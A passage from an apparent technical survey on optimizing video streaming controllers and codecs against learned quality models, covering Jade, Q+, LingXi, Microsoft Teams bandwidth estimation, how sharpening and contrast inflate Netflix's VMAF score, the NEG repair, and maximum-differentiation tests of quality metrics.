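Next they trained a policy by reinforcement learning on the network alone. Its video stalled 4.1% of the time, and the picture was no better than with a policy trained on the linear model.

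The policy trained on the network scored 21.17% lower on that network than the policy trained on the linear model, even though the linear-model policy had never received the network's score as a reward. Reinforcement learning therefore failed to find the better policy, rather than exploiting the network by raising the proxy score while viewers suffered.

The model's errors may still be the cause. A policy starts out choosing almost at random, which produces odd sessions with long stalls and poor pictures. If the network's score rises in the wrong direction for these sessions, each update can push the policy further that way until it settles on poor choices. Extrapolation would then have misled the search without giving the final policy a high score. The planner is a better candidate for a real exploit, since it compares the possible sequences for the next few chunks and can't get stuck like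 this. Even so, the five-chunk sequence with the highest score doesn't necessarily lead to the best whole session.

### Starting on the linear model

Jade's remedy is to train on a mixture of the two models that changes as the policy learns:

QoE* = ω × QoE_linear + (1 − ω) × QoE_network, with ω = H(π) / log 6.

H(π), the policy's entropy, measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices over the six available bitrates. If all six are equally likely, ω is 1 and the reward comes only from the linear model. If the policy gives one bitrate a probability of 90% and each of the others 2%, ω is about 0.27. Training steers the entropy toward 0.1, where ω is below 0.06 and the reward comes almost entirely from the network.

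The linear model is crude, but it penalizes stalls everywhere, so it can lead a random policy to reasonable behaviour. From then on, the policy should mostly produce ordinary sessions, where the neural network is more accurate. Jade also trains more on network recordings for which the policy's choices are still uncertain. The linear model has more weight on those recordings, which limits the damage from the neural network's errors. Training on the mixture scored about 25% higher than training on either model alone.

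The weakness of using entropy is that it measures how settled the policy is, while the danger depends on how reliable the network is for the sessions the policy produces. A settled policy means a reliable network only if the policy has settled on sessions like those that people rated. A policy that had settled on bad behavior would get almost all its reward from the network, and nothing in the mixture would correct it.

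### No new viewers

All of Jade's results come from simulation, and Huang and colleagues scored them with the same neural network that supplied most of the training reward. They didn't show the resulting streams to anyone.

On that score, Jade beat existing algorithms by 22.56 to 38.13% on slow connections. The paper is inconsistent about Jade's lead over Comyco, its closest rival, giving it as 8.09% in the introduction and 22.56% in the evaluation. On fast connections, Jade beat the cautious MPC by 36.32%.

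These percentages have no fixed meaning, because a model fitted to pairs has an arbitrary zero point. Scores of 1.00 and 1.36 differ by 36%, but adding 10 to both reduces the difference to about 3%. The same applies to the 21.17%, so only its direction is informative.

On fast connections, Jade and MPC differed by less than 2% in picture quality, stall ratio and smoothness. Huang and colleagues conclude that their network detects something the totals miss, such as the timing of stalls and quality changes. This may be true, because the order of events matters to viewers. But a policy trained to maximize the network's score would also exploit its quirks, and only new ratings could distinguish the two explanations. Simple controllers that never optimized any satisfaction score came within 1.86 to 2.53% of Jade on the same connections.

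SQoE-IV contains a better test of a learned objective. One of its five ABR algorithms, RDOS, is a policy that Duanmu and colleagues trained on KSQI, with a penalty for using bandwidth. Viewers rated its sessions about 30% higher than Pensieve's and 10% higher than those of the runner-up, a simple rule that picks the highest bitrate below the recent download speed. On poor connections RDOS started low, climbed gradually and then stayed at a middling bitrate, as a sensible engineer might have designed it to do. Here people judged the optimized streams, and their ratings agreed with the model. The researchers were testing their own algorithm, though. RDOS also differed from Pensieve both in using a constrained model and in using VMAF instead of bitrate, so its success can't show how much the constraints contributed.

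### Q+ and the monotonic network

*Progressive Learning with Human Feedback for Personalized Adaptive Video Streaming* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents Q+, a system that aims to keep the accuracy of a neural network without its mistake about stalls. Q+ fits a separate model for each viewer and forces it to be monotonic, so the score can move in only one direction as a given input increases.

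The network receives each stall time with its sign reversed, and the weights on these inputs and in all later layers must be zero or positive. A longer stall can therefore never raise the final score. The network is similarly constrained for the lowest bitrate and the lowest picture quality among recent chunks, so raising the whole sequence by the same amount never lowers the score. Jiang and colleagues left the differences between chunks unconstrained because improving the picture quality of a single chunk can create a jump that some viewers dislike.

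This constraint prevents policies from raising their scores just by stalling longer, but it doesn't set how much a stall lowers the score. A model whose score barely falls as stall time increases satisfies the constraint, and a policy trained on that model could still produce long stalls in return for a slightly sharper picture.

Q+ also uses more of the information in each rating than Jade does. If a viewer scores three sessions at 90, 50 and 45, Jade's loss uses only the order. Q+ also uses the fact that the gap between 90 and 50 is larger than the gap between 50 and 45, and penalizes the model if the gaps between its predicted scores have the opposite order. Jiang and colleagues avoided fitting the scores directly because the same person often gave the same session quite different scores in different sittings. In their tests, direct regression did no better than guessing. That is suspiciously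 bad, since a viewer's repeated scores mostly correlated above 0.6, and it may partly reflect a poorly trained baseline.

When Jiang and colleagues replaced the monotonic network with an ordinary one during policy training, performance dropped more than with any other change they tried, even though the ordinary network did at least as well on each viewer's held-out scores. Both networks ordered 89% of pairs correctly, and the ordinary network was better at comparing gaps, with 93% against 88%.

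The other safeguard is a supply of new ratings. After each round of viewing, the user scores a few sessions that the current policy produced. Q+ refits the model, recalculates the rewards of its stored experience, and continues training the policy. Ratings then accumulate for the kinds of sessions the policy produces, which a fixed data set can't guarantee. With five scores per round, Q+ overtook all competing controllers after three rounds. A version of Pensieve that received feedback in the same way got steadily worse.

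The users in these policy tests were simulated. Jiang and colleagues fitted a monotonic network to each of eight viewers' SQoE-IV scores and treated its output as that viewer's ratings. These simulated viewers can never prefer a longer stall, and the monotonic reward model assumes this from the start, unlike the ordinary network. The assumption is very plausible for real viewers, but building it into the simulated ones accounts for part of the monotonic model's advantage. The simulated ratings also didn't drift between sittings, unlike the real ones, so Q+ would probably learn less from fifteen scores given by a real person.

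### Tuning to what each viewer does

Streaming companies seldom want to interrupt people for ratings, so their recent personalized systems learn from behaviour. *DIGITWISE* (2025) fits models of individual viewers' sensitivities to predict their engagement, and uses them to compare controllers and bitrate ladders before deployment. In *Towards User-level QoE*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran a personalized controller, LingXi, on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform with about 400 million daily users.

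A five-day trial first compared three controllers: the existing one, one that favoured picture quality and one that favoured fewer stalls. The controller that favoured fewer stalls scored highest on the usual linear formula, but none of the three consistently led on watch time. Five days may be too short to detect a small effect, but the formula was evidently no longer much of a guide to watch time at Kuaishou. More than 90% of users there have no stalls in a day.

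Jia and colleagues then looked at when people leave a video. The chance of leaving during a given chunk varied by about a tenth of a percentage point with picture quality, about one point with switches in quality, and ten points or more with stalls. Roughly 20% of users tolerated almost no stalling, while another 20% sat through more than five seconds.

LingXi personalizes only its predictions of how users respond to stalls. A neural network uses a user's recent history to predict whether a stall will make them leave. For picture quality and smoothness, the system uses population averages, because random variation would hide any personal pattern. Once a user has had more than two stalls, it simulates further viewing under different settings and keeps the setting with the lowest predicted exit rate.

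In the live test, that setting was a single number, β. The controller picks the highest bitrate whose expected download time is below β times the seconds of video in the buffer. With ten seconds buffered, a β of 0.9 allows downloads expected to take under nine seconds, and a β of 0.5 allows only those under five. An error in the fitted model can therefore lead the controller to pick bitrates that are too high or too low for a particular person, but it can't change the rule for picking them.

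The test covered 8% of Kuaishou's traffic, with five days of measurement before the change and five after. Total watch time rose by 0.146%, with a standard error of about 0.04 percentage points, and stall time fell by 1.3%. On connections below 2 Mbps, stalling fell by up to 15%. These gains are small, but they were measured in real viewers' behavior rather than predicted by the model that guided the controller.

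Watch time can differ from satisfaction. LingXi raises β for people who stay through long stalls, which increases their risk of further stalls. Some of them may not mind, while others may be annoyed but want to see how the video ends. The exit data can't distinguish between the two groups.

Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A User-Item Aware Encoding Framework for Short Video*, describe a coarser approach at ByteDance. Their system chooses the bitrates to encode for each video on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and handles tens of millions of videos a day. It sorts users into four groups by device, network and viewing history, and predicts which groups will watch a new video. The weight on stalls relative to picture quality ranges from 0.1 for the group with the best connections to 1.5 for the group with the worst. The researchers set these weights by hand after looking at how each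 group's streams performed. With five bitrates per video, the group weights raised a simulated linear score from 60.71 to 61.30. The score's own weights were also set by hand.

### A learned reward on Microsoft Teams

The best check of a rating-based reward against live users comes from video calls. In *Human-in-the-Loop Bandwidth Estimation*, Khairy, Mittag and colleagues (2025) trained the part of Microsoft Teams that estimates how much data a connection can carry. They fitted models of audio and video quality to people's ratings, then trained smaller models to reproduce those predictions from call statistics, because the original models needed the actual audio and video. The reward is a weighted average of the predicted audio and video scores.

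The policy learned from records of about a million real calls managed by the old controller, without experimenting on real or simulated calls. The main training step imitates the old controller's recorded actions, giving more weight to those that led to better predicted quality than usual. This keeps the policy close to behaviour whose results were recorded, which addresses extrapolation by restricting the optimizer instead of the model.

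In a two-week randomized trial of more than 25 million calls, the predicted audio score barely changed, and the predicted video score rose from 4.1700 to 4.1721. Among rated calls, the share rated poor fell from 1.80% to 1.60%, a relative drop of 11.41%. Khairy and colleagues had chosen this share as their main measure in advance. The p-value was 0.022, which is decent but not overwhelming evidence.

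An 11% drop in complaints is compatible with a gain of only 0.05% in the predicted score. Most calls were fine before the change, so improving the few that people complain about barely raises the average. If one call in 500 improves by a full point and the rest stay the same, the average rises by 0.002, which is about the gain in the video model's score.

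## Video encoders tuned to Netflix's quality score

Jade and the RDOS policy both relied on VMAF (Video Multimethod Assessment Fusion) for picture quality, so any error in VMAF became an error in what they optimized. VMAF is also a fitted satisfaction model, which Netflix released in 2016. Engineers use it to compare encoders, the programs that compress video. An encoder that reaches the same VMAF score with fewer bits looks like the better product, so its developers have a reason to raise the score however they can. According to VMAF's software page, the Alliance for Open Media, the industry group behind the AV1 video format, made the package its standard tool for computing metrics in codec tests.

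### Hand-built features and a fitted regression

VMAF is a full-reference metric, like SSIM. For each compressed frame, it computes six numbers with formulas that engineers designed from theories of vision. Four are values of VIF (visual information fidelity) at four scales, from fine to coarse. VIF estimates how much of the original's information survives. The fifth number, DLM (detail loss metric), estimates how much visible detail remains. The sixth, motion, measures how much the picture changes from one frame to the next.

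People's ratings come in only at the last step, where support vector regression turns the six features into one score. In general form,

score(x) = b + Σ wᵢ K(xᵢ, x).

Here x holds the features of the new frame, xᵢ holds those of a training example, and K measures how similar the two are. Fitting sets the weights wᵢ and the constant b so that the scores match the mean opinion scores of the training clips, ignoring errors below a small tolerance. Streaming Learning Center's *Best Practices for Netflix’s VMAF Metric* equates a rating of "bad" with a VMAF of about 20 and "excellent" with 100. If the ratings in between are evenly spaced, a VMAF of 70 is halfway between "fair" and "good".

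Netflix built VMAF for its own service. Li (2020) explains in *On VMAF's property in the presence of image enhancement operations* that it was meant for professionally made films and shows that had lost quality through compression and scaling. Both processes remove detail, so the training clips probably contained few frames with more contrast than the original. VIF and DLM can still return values for such frames, and the regression will turn those values into a score.

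### Why extra contrast raises the score

VIF treats a small patch of the original as a signal C with variance σ_C². It assumes that the processed patch D is a scaled copy of C plus noise, D = gC + V, and that the viewer's eye adds further noise with variance σ_N². The best estimates of the gain g and the variance of V are

g = σ_CD / σ_C² and σ_V² = σ_D² − g σ_CD,

where σ_D² is the variance of the processed patch and σ_CD is the covariance of the two patches. VIF then divides the information that reaches the viewer from the processed frame by the information that would reach the viewer from the original:

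VIF = Σ log₂(1 + g²σ_C² / (σ_V² + σ_N²)) / Σ log₂(1 + σ_C² / σ_N²).

Both sums run over all patches. For two identical frames, g is 1 and σ_V² is 0, so VIF is 1. Compression usually blurs the picture and adds noise, which makes g less than 1 and σ_V² greater than 0, so VIF falls below 1.

Now suppose someone multiplies the contrast by 1.5, so that D = 1.5C. The covariance becomes 1.5σ_C² and the variance of D becomes 2.25σ_C². Therefore

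g = 1.5σ_C² / σ_C² = 1.5,

σ_V² = 2.25σ_C² − 1.5 × 1.5σ_C² = 0.

In these terms, the processed patch carries a stronger signal with no added noise. If the patch's variance is 10 times the eye's noise, its VIF is log₂(23.5)/log₂(11), or about 1.32. At 100 times the noise it is about 1.17, so the bonus is largest where the original detail is faint. This is partly reasonable, because a faint texture is easier to see with more contrast. But VIF keeps rising with g even when the contrast becomes excessive.

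DLM gets a similar result in a different way. It breaks the original and processed frames into wavelet coefficients, which give the strength of vertical, horizontal and diagonal detail at each place and at four scales. It then splits each coefficient T of the processed frame into a restored part R and an additive impairment A. Normally R can't exceed the original coefficient O. If O is 10, a T of 7 gives an R of 7, while a T of 15 gives an R of 10 and an A of 5. DLM is roughly the total strength of R divided by that of O, after adjustments for what the eye can see.

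DLM has an exception for contrast enhancement. If the ratio of the vertical and horizontal coefficients at a spot changes so little that the angle they define shifts by less than one degree, all of T counts as restored. Coefficients of 10 and 6 that grow to 15 and 9 pass this test, and R is then larger than O. If they become 15 and 6, the angle changes by about nine degrees and the usual limit applies.

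The credit for contrast was therefore deliberate. But the same designers had paired DLM with a second measure for the additive part A, because they thought people react differently to lost detail and to added impairments. Netflix used only DLM, so VMAF had no feature devoted to things that processing adds to a picture, such as halos around edges.

Li tried two common enhancements on a single frame of *Akiyo*, a small standard test clip. One was unsharp masking, which subtracts a blurred copy from the frame and adds the difference back:

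sharpened = frame + a × (frame − blurred frame).

Li set the amount a to 1. The other was histogram equalization, which spreads the brightness values over more of the available range. Neither frame went through an encoder. VMAF normally limits its scores to between 0 and 100, but Li turned this limit off to show the full effect.

| Frame | VIF, fine to coarse | DLM | VMAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.000, 1.000, 1.000, 1.000 | 1.000 | 97.4 |
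| Sharpened | 0.762, 0.964, 0.992, 0.999 | 1.069 | 112.0 |
| Histogram-equalized | 1.054, 1.079, 1.077, 1.069 | 1.168 | 144.0 |

Every VIF value for the equalized frame is above 1, as the derivation predicts, so the 1.5 example explains contrast stretching well. The sharpened frame's VIF is below 1 at all four scales, presumably because sharpening changes each patch in ways that a single gain can't describe, and the formula counts the remainder as noise. Despite the low VIF, DLM alone raises the sharpened frame's score by almost 15 points, because of its one-degree exception.

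A score of 144 doesn't correspond to any rating, since "excellent" is 100. The regression produces it by extrapolating beyond the clips Netflix fitted it to. With the usual cut-off at 100, both enhanced frames would score 100, only slightly above the untouched original. A compressed frame starts lower, so its score can rise further before reaching the cut-off, which makes the effect useful to an encoder.

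### An encoder that searches for the score

In 2020, Google engineers added a VMAF mode to libaom, AOMedia's reference encoder for AV1. The mode sharpens the video before compressing it. AOMedia's published code chooses the amount of sharpening by starting at zero and raising it in steps of 0.05, computing the VMAF of the sharpened frame against the original each time. It stops when the score no longer rises, or after 20 steps, and returns the amount one step before the last one tried. The largest possible result is 0.95, close to the amount Li used on *Akiyo*.

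This loop is about as simple as an optimizer can be. It has no second metric and no penalty for departing from the original, so only VMAF's response can stop it before the twentieth step. It also runs on uncompressed frames, which have no lost detail to restore.

Sharpening usually makes a video harder to compress, because fine detail takes many bits, but it raises the VMAF score enough to make up for this. The encoder can then compress more heavily, discarding more of the picture, and still reach the VMAF it would have had without sharpening. *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG* (Siniukov, Antsiferova and colleagues, 2021) cites the developers' own measurements. With preprocessing, the VMAF mode saved 37.91% of the bitrate at equal VMAF, compared with 4.69% when VMAF only guided the encoder's choices about where to use bits. A 5 Mbps stream would need about 3.1 Mbps in the first case and 4.8 in the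 second.

The smaller figure is the more believable measure of better compression, although it also depends on VMAF. Most of the larger figure comes from changing the picture before compression. That change could still be worthwhile if viewers liked it, but equal VMAF scores can't show that they did.

Li compared tuned and ordinary encodes of the *Akiyo* frame at the same quality setting. The tuned encode scored 104.8 and the ordinary one 95.1. Three of the tuned encode's four VIF values were lower than the ordinary encode's, and the fourth was higher by only 0.0009, so by VIF it had lost more information. Its higher score came from DLM, which was 1.038 against 0.993 for the ordinary encode. This is one frame of a low-resolution clip, and Li gives no bitrates, so the comparison illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how large the effect is in practice.

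SVT-AV1, another AOMedia encoder, gained a VMAF mode in 2026 that doesn't compute VMAF. StreamingMeme's *SVT-AV1 adds VMAF tuning without runtime VMAF evaluation* describes a fixed recipe that applies an unsharp mask to the brightness of each frame. The mask's strength is the smaller of two values, one based on how heavily the encoder is compressing and the other on the frame's spatial activity. The encoder sharpens noisy frames less and limits how far the filter can change the picture.

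These limits make it more conservative than libaom's original loop, and they may well prevent the ugliest results. But the developers have also moved the optimization from the encoder to the design stage. They know that sharpening raises VMAF, so the encoder no longer has to run the metric on each frame. The computation this required had been a practical obstacle to using such modes widely.

### What viewers made of the higher scores

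Researchers at Moscow State University reported in 2019 that sharpening and histogram equalization could raise VMAF, Netflix's quality score, by 5 to 6%, but they didn't ask viewers how the videos looked. Siniukov and colleagues, from the same laboratory, searched more thoroughly for ways to raise the score and then ran a viewing test.

The researchers collected 618 full-HD videos, including professional footage, amateur clips and computer graphics. They applied sharpening, gamma correction (which brightens or darkens the middle tones), several forms of tone mapping (which compresses a wide range of brightness into a narrower one), and filters whose weights they adjusted by following an estimated gradient of VMAF. For filters with several settings, they used a genetic algorithm to search for the combination with the highest score. It kept the best settings from each round, varied them at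 random and tested the results on the first ten frames of each video.

The strongest filter was CLAHE, a form of histogram equalization that works region by region and limits how far it stretches the contrast. It raised VMAF by a median of 50.2%. The largest increase was 218.8%, which gives a score above 300, since an untouched video scores close to 100. Even plain histogram equalization, which has no settings to tune, raised the score by 37.9% or more on a quarter of the videos. The gains remained after compression with x265, a widely used encoder, at 2 to 10 Mbps, and were generally larger at high bitrates. Heavy compression probably removes some of the detail that the filters add.

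For the viewing test, 114 people recruited online chose the better-looking of two versions of the same picture. The test used six videos, each in its original form and five filtered versions. After excluding people who failed questions with an obvious answer, Siniukov and colleagues had 1,584 choices, or about 18 for each pair of versions.

The original won 58.3% of its direct comparisons, even though it had the lowest VMAF score and the filters had raised VMAF by 46% on average. The researchers interpret this result as mostly indistinguishable. In the Thurstone model, 58.3% corresponds to a quality gap of only about 0.21, so the difference was small, but it probably wasn't zero. If the choices were spread evenly over the pairs, about 528 of them involved the original, and chance alone would seldom produce a majority that large.

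The ranking of the filters is stronger evidence against VMAF than the average, because the versions viewers liked most and least had almost equal gains in the score. A tone-mapping filter raised VMAF by 37.0% and ranked first with viewers, ahead of the original, while sharpening combined with gamma correction raised it by 34.6% and ranked last. Siniukov and colleagues also inspected videos whose VMAF had risen by more than 50 points and judged that quality had usually fallen, but this inspection was not part of the panel test.

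The success of tone mapping also supports the other side of the argument, that some enhancement really does please people. A metric that counts every departure from the original as damage won't capture this. Li grants that sharpening and contrast can improve a picture if applied well. Siniukov and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which blurring a video before compression lowered PSNR, a simple measure of pixel error, but made the result look better to viewers. Ma, Wu and colleagues complain in *Rate-Perception Optimized Preprocessing for Video Coding* (2023) that few researchers have studied preprocessing as a way to improve the trade-off between bitrate and quality. So some of libaom's 37.91% may be a real saving.

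How much of the improvement is real depends on the point at which people stop liking the extra contrast, and VMAF can't be used to find that point. Paired comparisons are also biased, because people choosing the prettier of two pictures may pick a brightened version of a scene the director meant to be dark. Siniukov and colleagues recognize this and recommend checking similarity to the original as well as asking viewers.

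### The no-enhancement-gain repair

Li's memo of July 2020 introduced a version of VMAF called NEG, for "no enhancement gain". It keeps the same regression and weights and changes only the two features that could exceed 1.

In VIF, NEG replaces each local gain with

g ← min(g, 1).

DLM still has the one-degree exception, but R can no longer be larger in magnitude than O. Users can set both limits above 1 to allow a little enhancement. With both at 1, Li's *Akiyo* frames score as follows.

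| Frame | Default VMAF | NEG |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| Sharpened | 112.0 | 85.3 |
| Histogram-equalized | 144.0 | 78.7 |
| Ordinary AV1 encode | 95.1 | 93.4 |
| AV1 encode tuned for VMAF | 104.8 | 87.7 |

The ranking reverses. The tuned encode led by 9.7 points and now trails by 5.7.

With the cap, the sharpened frame scores 12 points below the original because NEG limits the gain but leaves the noise term alone. Take a patch whose variance is 100 times the eye's noise, and suppose that sharpening gives it a gain of 1.3 along with leftover noise half as strong as the eye's. Without the cap, the gain more than offsets the leftover noise, and the patch's VIF is log₂(1 + 169/1.5)/log₂(101), or about 1.03. With g capped at 1, the VIF falls to log₂(1 + 100/1.5)/log₂(101), or about 0.91. Something similar probably happens in DLM, where the surplus detail now counts as an impairment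 that masks the rest.

NEG scores can drop sharply even after simple changes. Li raised the contrast of the *Akiyo* frame linearly, and its NEG score fell to 88.0, more than nine points below the original's. The altered frame scored 0.987 out of 1 on SSIM, the structural metric used on Puffer.

On ordinary compressed video, NEG predicts people's ratings about as well as the default does. Li compared them on two sets of rated clips, one with compression and scaling and one with compression only, and the correlations with people's ratings were nearly the same. Compression and scaling almost always give g below 1, where the cap has no effect. g exceeds 1 in a few patches, so scores typically fall by one to three points, but a small and fairly even drop barely affects the correlation.

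Default VMAF and NEG were equally accurate on the clips people had rated, so the developers' usual test showed no difference between them. Yet default VMAF put the tuned encode almost ten points ahead, while NEG put it almost six points behind.

These results also don't show that NEG's ranking matches viewers' preferences, because nobody rated Li's sharpened and equalized frames. NEG gives no credit for improving on the original, which is a choice about what to measure. Li defends that choice because people comparing codecs want to know how well each one compresses, and it is hard to separate an encoder from a filter hidden inside it. For that comparison, a sharpening filter shouldn't raise the score, even if viewers love the result.

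Users therefore have to choose between two scores. Streaming Learning Center's *Netflix Addresses VMAF Hackability with New Model* suggests using default VMAF for everyday configuration and NEG for comparing codecs or preprocessing, with some viewing tests in addition. That is reasonable if none of the everyday settings sharpen the picture. But if those settings include a VMAF mode, choosing by default VMAF rewards the sharpening, which is the problem NEG was supposed to fix.

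Fora Soft, a company that builds video software, recommends computing both scores and checking the gap between them. In Li's figures, the gap is 1.7 points for the ordinary encode and 17.1 for the tuned one. A large gap is a useful and easily computed warning that something has enhanced the picture, but only viewers can tell whether the enhancement was welcome.

### Optimizing against the repaired score

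Siniukov and colleagues also attacked NEG, using compressed versions of 22 videos. The filter that raised the score most was sharpening combined with gamma correction, which viewers had ranked last. It raised NEG by 5.93% on average and 23.6% at most, with gains above 5% on 15 of the videos. The same combination raised default VMAF far more, so the repair removed most of the exploit.

They don't explain why it still works, but the formula suggests a reason. NEG's cap affects only gains above 1, and compression pushes the gain below 1. Sharpening a frame beforehand can offset some of that loss, so that the gain after compression is, say, 0.95 instead of 0.85. The full difference counts toward the NEG score. Sometimes this is a real improvement, because the viewer sees contrast that the encoder would have removed. But the difference counts just as much when the sharpening also produces a halo.

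AOMedia then added a mode to libaom that tunes for NEG, the score Netflix had introduced so that people could compare encoders fairly.

Learned image compression, a newer kind of codec, gives an optimizer much more freedom. One neural network (the encoder) turns a picture into a compact code, and another (the decoder) turns the code back into a picture. Developers train both by gradient descent. NEG was an attractive training target because Jenadeleh and others had found that, of the metrics they tested, it agreed best with people's judgments of images from JPEG AI, the first standard for such codecs. Programmers had also rewritten VMAF to supply gradients, so developers could train a codec on it directly.

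Fingscheidt, Karabutov and colleagues (2026), in *On Optimizing Image Codecs for VMAF NEG*, did this with three existing codecs, Cheng2020, Mbt2018 and TCM. They first trained each codec to minimize mean squared pixel error (MSE). Then they trained either its encoder or its decoder for ten more passes through the data with NEG as the only measure of quality, keeping the bitrate within 1% of its previous value. The table gives PSNR in decibels, where higher means less pixel error, followed by the NEG score for brightness.

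| Codec | Before | Encoder trained on NEG | Decoder trained on NEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng2020 | 31.55 dB, 79.8 | 29.22 dB, 82.8 | 13.86 dB, 85.1 |
| Mbt2018 | 31.68 dB, 78.8 | 29.94 dB, 82.5 | 20.91 dB, 82.0 |
| TCM | 35.20 dB, 87.2 | 31.91 dB, 89.4 | 13.61 dB, 89.9 |

NEG rose and PSNR fell in all six cases. With the Cheng2020 decoder, PSNR fell by 17.7 dB, so the mean squared error grew almost sixtyfold and a typical error went from about 7 brightness levels out of 255 to about 52. That decoder's pictures had horizontal lines and ripples, and the other two decoders produced checkerboard patterns.

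The encoder results are ambiguous because PSNR is a poor measure of satisfaction, and a codec can lose 2 dB and look better. The decoder results are unambiguous because stripes look bad to people regardless of any metric. Fingscheidt and colleagues relied on other metrics and their own inspection instead of a viewer panel, which seems enough for damage this obvious.

Part of the collapse may come from a drift in overall brightness, which VMAF's features don't measure. VIF depends only on variances and covariances, and DLM only on detail coefficients. Adding 50 levels to the brightness of every pixel changes none of these, as long as no pixel reaches the end of the range, so nothing in the NEG loss penalizes such a shift. The TCM decoder's results fit this explanation. Its PSNR was the worst of all, but it still scored 0.931 out of 1 on MS-SSIM, a multi-scale version of SSIM that mostly compares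 structure. However, Fingscheidt and colleagues describe patterns, not a change in brightness, so a drift could explain only part of the collapse, if any.

Retraining the decoder probably did so much more damage than retraining the encoder because the decoder had fewer constraints. When only the encoder is retrained, the codes can change, but the picture still comes from the original decoder, which was trained to keep pixel error low. Nothing comparable limits the output of a retrained decoder. Retraining the last layers was especially harmful to PSNR. A single pass of retraining on only the final block of Cheng2020's decoder, which has roughly 14,000 parameters, lowered PSNR to 23.49 dB while NEG rose by two points. Retraining the first block, which is more than 20 times as large, lowered PSNR by only 0.6 dB.

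Their remedy is to mix NEG with two older measures:

L = rate + λ[α × MSE + β × (1 − MS-SSIM) + γ × (100 − NEG)].

The rate is the number of bits per pixel, λ sets how much quality matters relative to bits, and α, β and γ add up to 1. Scaling factors, omitted here, bring the three quality terms to a similar size. An output now has to do well on all three to get a low loss. MSE is particularly effective at keeping the output close to the original, because it is zero only for an exact copy.

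With 80% of the weight on NEG and only 10% on each of the other two measures, the Cheng2020 decoder's PSNR was 31.09 dB instead of 13.86. Its NEG score was 81.8, compared with 79.6 after training on MSE alone and 85.1 after training on NEG alone. Including the other two measures therefore removed more than half of the apparent improvement from pure NEG training.

Fingscheidt and colleagues recommend putting 20% of the weight on MSE for encoders and 80% for decoders, with the rest split evenly between MS-SSIM and NEG. There is strong evidence that the mixture prevents a collapse, but little support for these exact weights, because they chose them by ranking each version on PSNR, MS-SSIM and NEG, the same measures that make up the loss. That ranking favors balanced mixtures. They also found the decoder's pictures hard to tell apart by eye, except for those from training on NEG alone.

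The mixture also has a drawback, because MSE penalizes welcome changes along with unwelcome ones and so pulls the codec toward copying the original. Lavrushkin and others (2025), discussed by Fingscheidt and colleagues, changed the metric instead. They generated distorted images that fooled both VMAF and a neural network trained to imitate it, added them to the training data, and trained a more robust imitation. This resembles Q+'s practice of collecting new ratings where the policy goes. In both cases, the new data cover only the exploits that somebody has already found.

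### VMAF v1

In June 2026 Netflix released a new generation of models, VMAF v1, and kept the old ones available as v0. Fora Soft reports that v1 applies NEG's limit by default, with no separate model to choose. Users now have to opt in to get credit for enhancement, which was the default six years earlier.

According to Fora Soft, Netflix also changed the features. It removed VIF, one of the two features through which contrast could raise the score. It added AIM, the measure of additive impairments that the first VMAF left out. It also added colour information and CAMBI, Netflix's detector for banding, the visible steps that compression can leave in a smooth sky.

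AIM may turn out to be the most important of these for an encoder that sharpens, because the cap only stops surplus detail from raising the score, while a measure of impairments can lower the score for it. Whether AIM does so depends on how v1 computes A. Under DLM's original exception, R equals T wherever contrast rises evenly, so A is zero there and AIM detects no impairment. If v1 applies the cap before computing A, the surplus goes into A and counts against the frame.

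Adding the missing features should close known gaps, but an optimizer could still find others. NEG is a reason for caution because it predicted ratings well and withstood most of the simple filters, yet failed badly when a decoder was trained on it directly. A comparable test of v1 would be to train a codec on the new score and show people the resulting pictures.

Many encoders will be judged by the old score for some time. Fora Soft says most tools in 2026 still run v0, whose default model has no cap, and its *VMAF explained* warns against mixing scores from the two generations. A company with years of v0 results can't switch without losing the ability to compare new scores with old ones. Until it switches, a sharpening recipe like SVT-AV1's can still raise its scores.

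## Images built to make quality models disagree

Default VMAF and NEG disagreed sharply only on enhanced pictures, which codec developers made for their own purposes. In *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, Wang and Simoncelli (2008) proposed using a computer to find images on which quality models disagree, then asking people to settle the disagreements.

### Holding one score fixed and pushing the other

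To compare two quality models, the researcher starts from one image and searches for two altered versions that keep the first model's score unchanged. One version has the highest score the search can get from the second model, and the other has the lowest. Viewers then say which version looks better. If they easily agree, the first model is wrong to rate the two as equal. The researcher then swaps the models' roles and repeats the search.

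Wang and Simoncelli illustrate this with the contrast between a bright square and its darker background. One model measures contrast as the difference between the two brightness levels, while the other divides that difference by the background's brightness. Suppose the screen can show brightness levels from 10 to 200, and the search starts with a square at level 60 on a background at level 40.

| Image | Background | Square | Difference model | Ratio model |
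|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 60 | 20 | 0.50 |
| Same difference, highest ratio | 10 | 30 | 20 | 2.00 |
| Same difference, lowest ratio | 180 | 200 | 20 | 0.11 |
| Same ratio, largest difference | 133.3 | 200 | 66.7 | 0.50 |
| Same ratio, smallest difference | 10 | 15 | 5 | 0.50 |

People now judge only two pairs. If nearly everyone sees more contrast in the square of 30 on 10 than in the square of 200 on 180, the difference model has failed. If people split evenly between 200 on 133.3 and 15 on 10, the ratio model has passed, at least from this starting point.

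Photographs have too many pixels for an exact solution, so the computer adds noise to an original and then changes the noisy copy in small steps. Let G₁ and G₂ be the gradients of the two scores, which give the effect of each pixel on each score. To change the second score while holding the first, the computer moves the image along

G = G₂ − (G₂·G₁ / G₁·G₁) G₁.

This removes the part of G₂ that would change the first score. With two pixels, if G₁ = (1, 1) and G₂ = (3, 1), then G = (1, −1). Brightening the first pixel and darkening the second by the same amount raises the second score without changing the first score. This is exact only for very small steps, so the computer corrects the first score after each step.

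Wang and Simoncelli used this method to compare MSE with SSIM. Ten photographs at ten noise levels gave 200 pairs, and five people judged each pair twice. At low noise they could only guess. At higher noise they reliably told apart images with equal MSE, but disagreed with one another about images with equal SSIM. This result favours SSIM, although some of the equal-SSIM pairs also differed visibly. The panel was tiny and included one of the two authors, both of whom had helped develop SSIM.

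A pair of images that viewers easily tell apart is a counterexample however the computer found it, but a pair that looks alike proves little, because the search can get stuck before it reaches the most extreme image.

### Choosing pairs from a large collection

Images made this way may look like nothing a camera or codec would produce, and the search needs the gradients of both models. Ma, Duanmu and colleagues (2020), in *Group Maximum Differentiation Competition*, search a large collection of existing images instead. They score every image with every model, pick one model as the "defender", and sort the images into bins that it rates about the same. From each bin they take the images that another model, the "attacker", scores highest and lowest, and show that pair to viewers. Every model takes a turn as defender against all the others.

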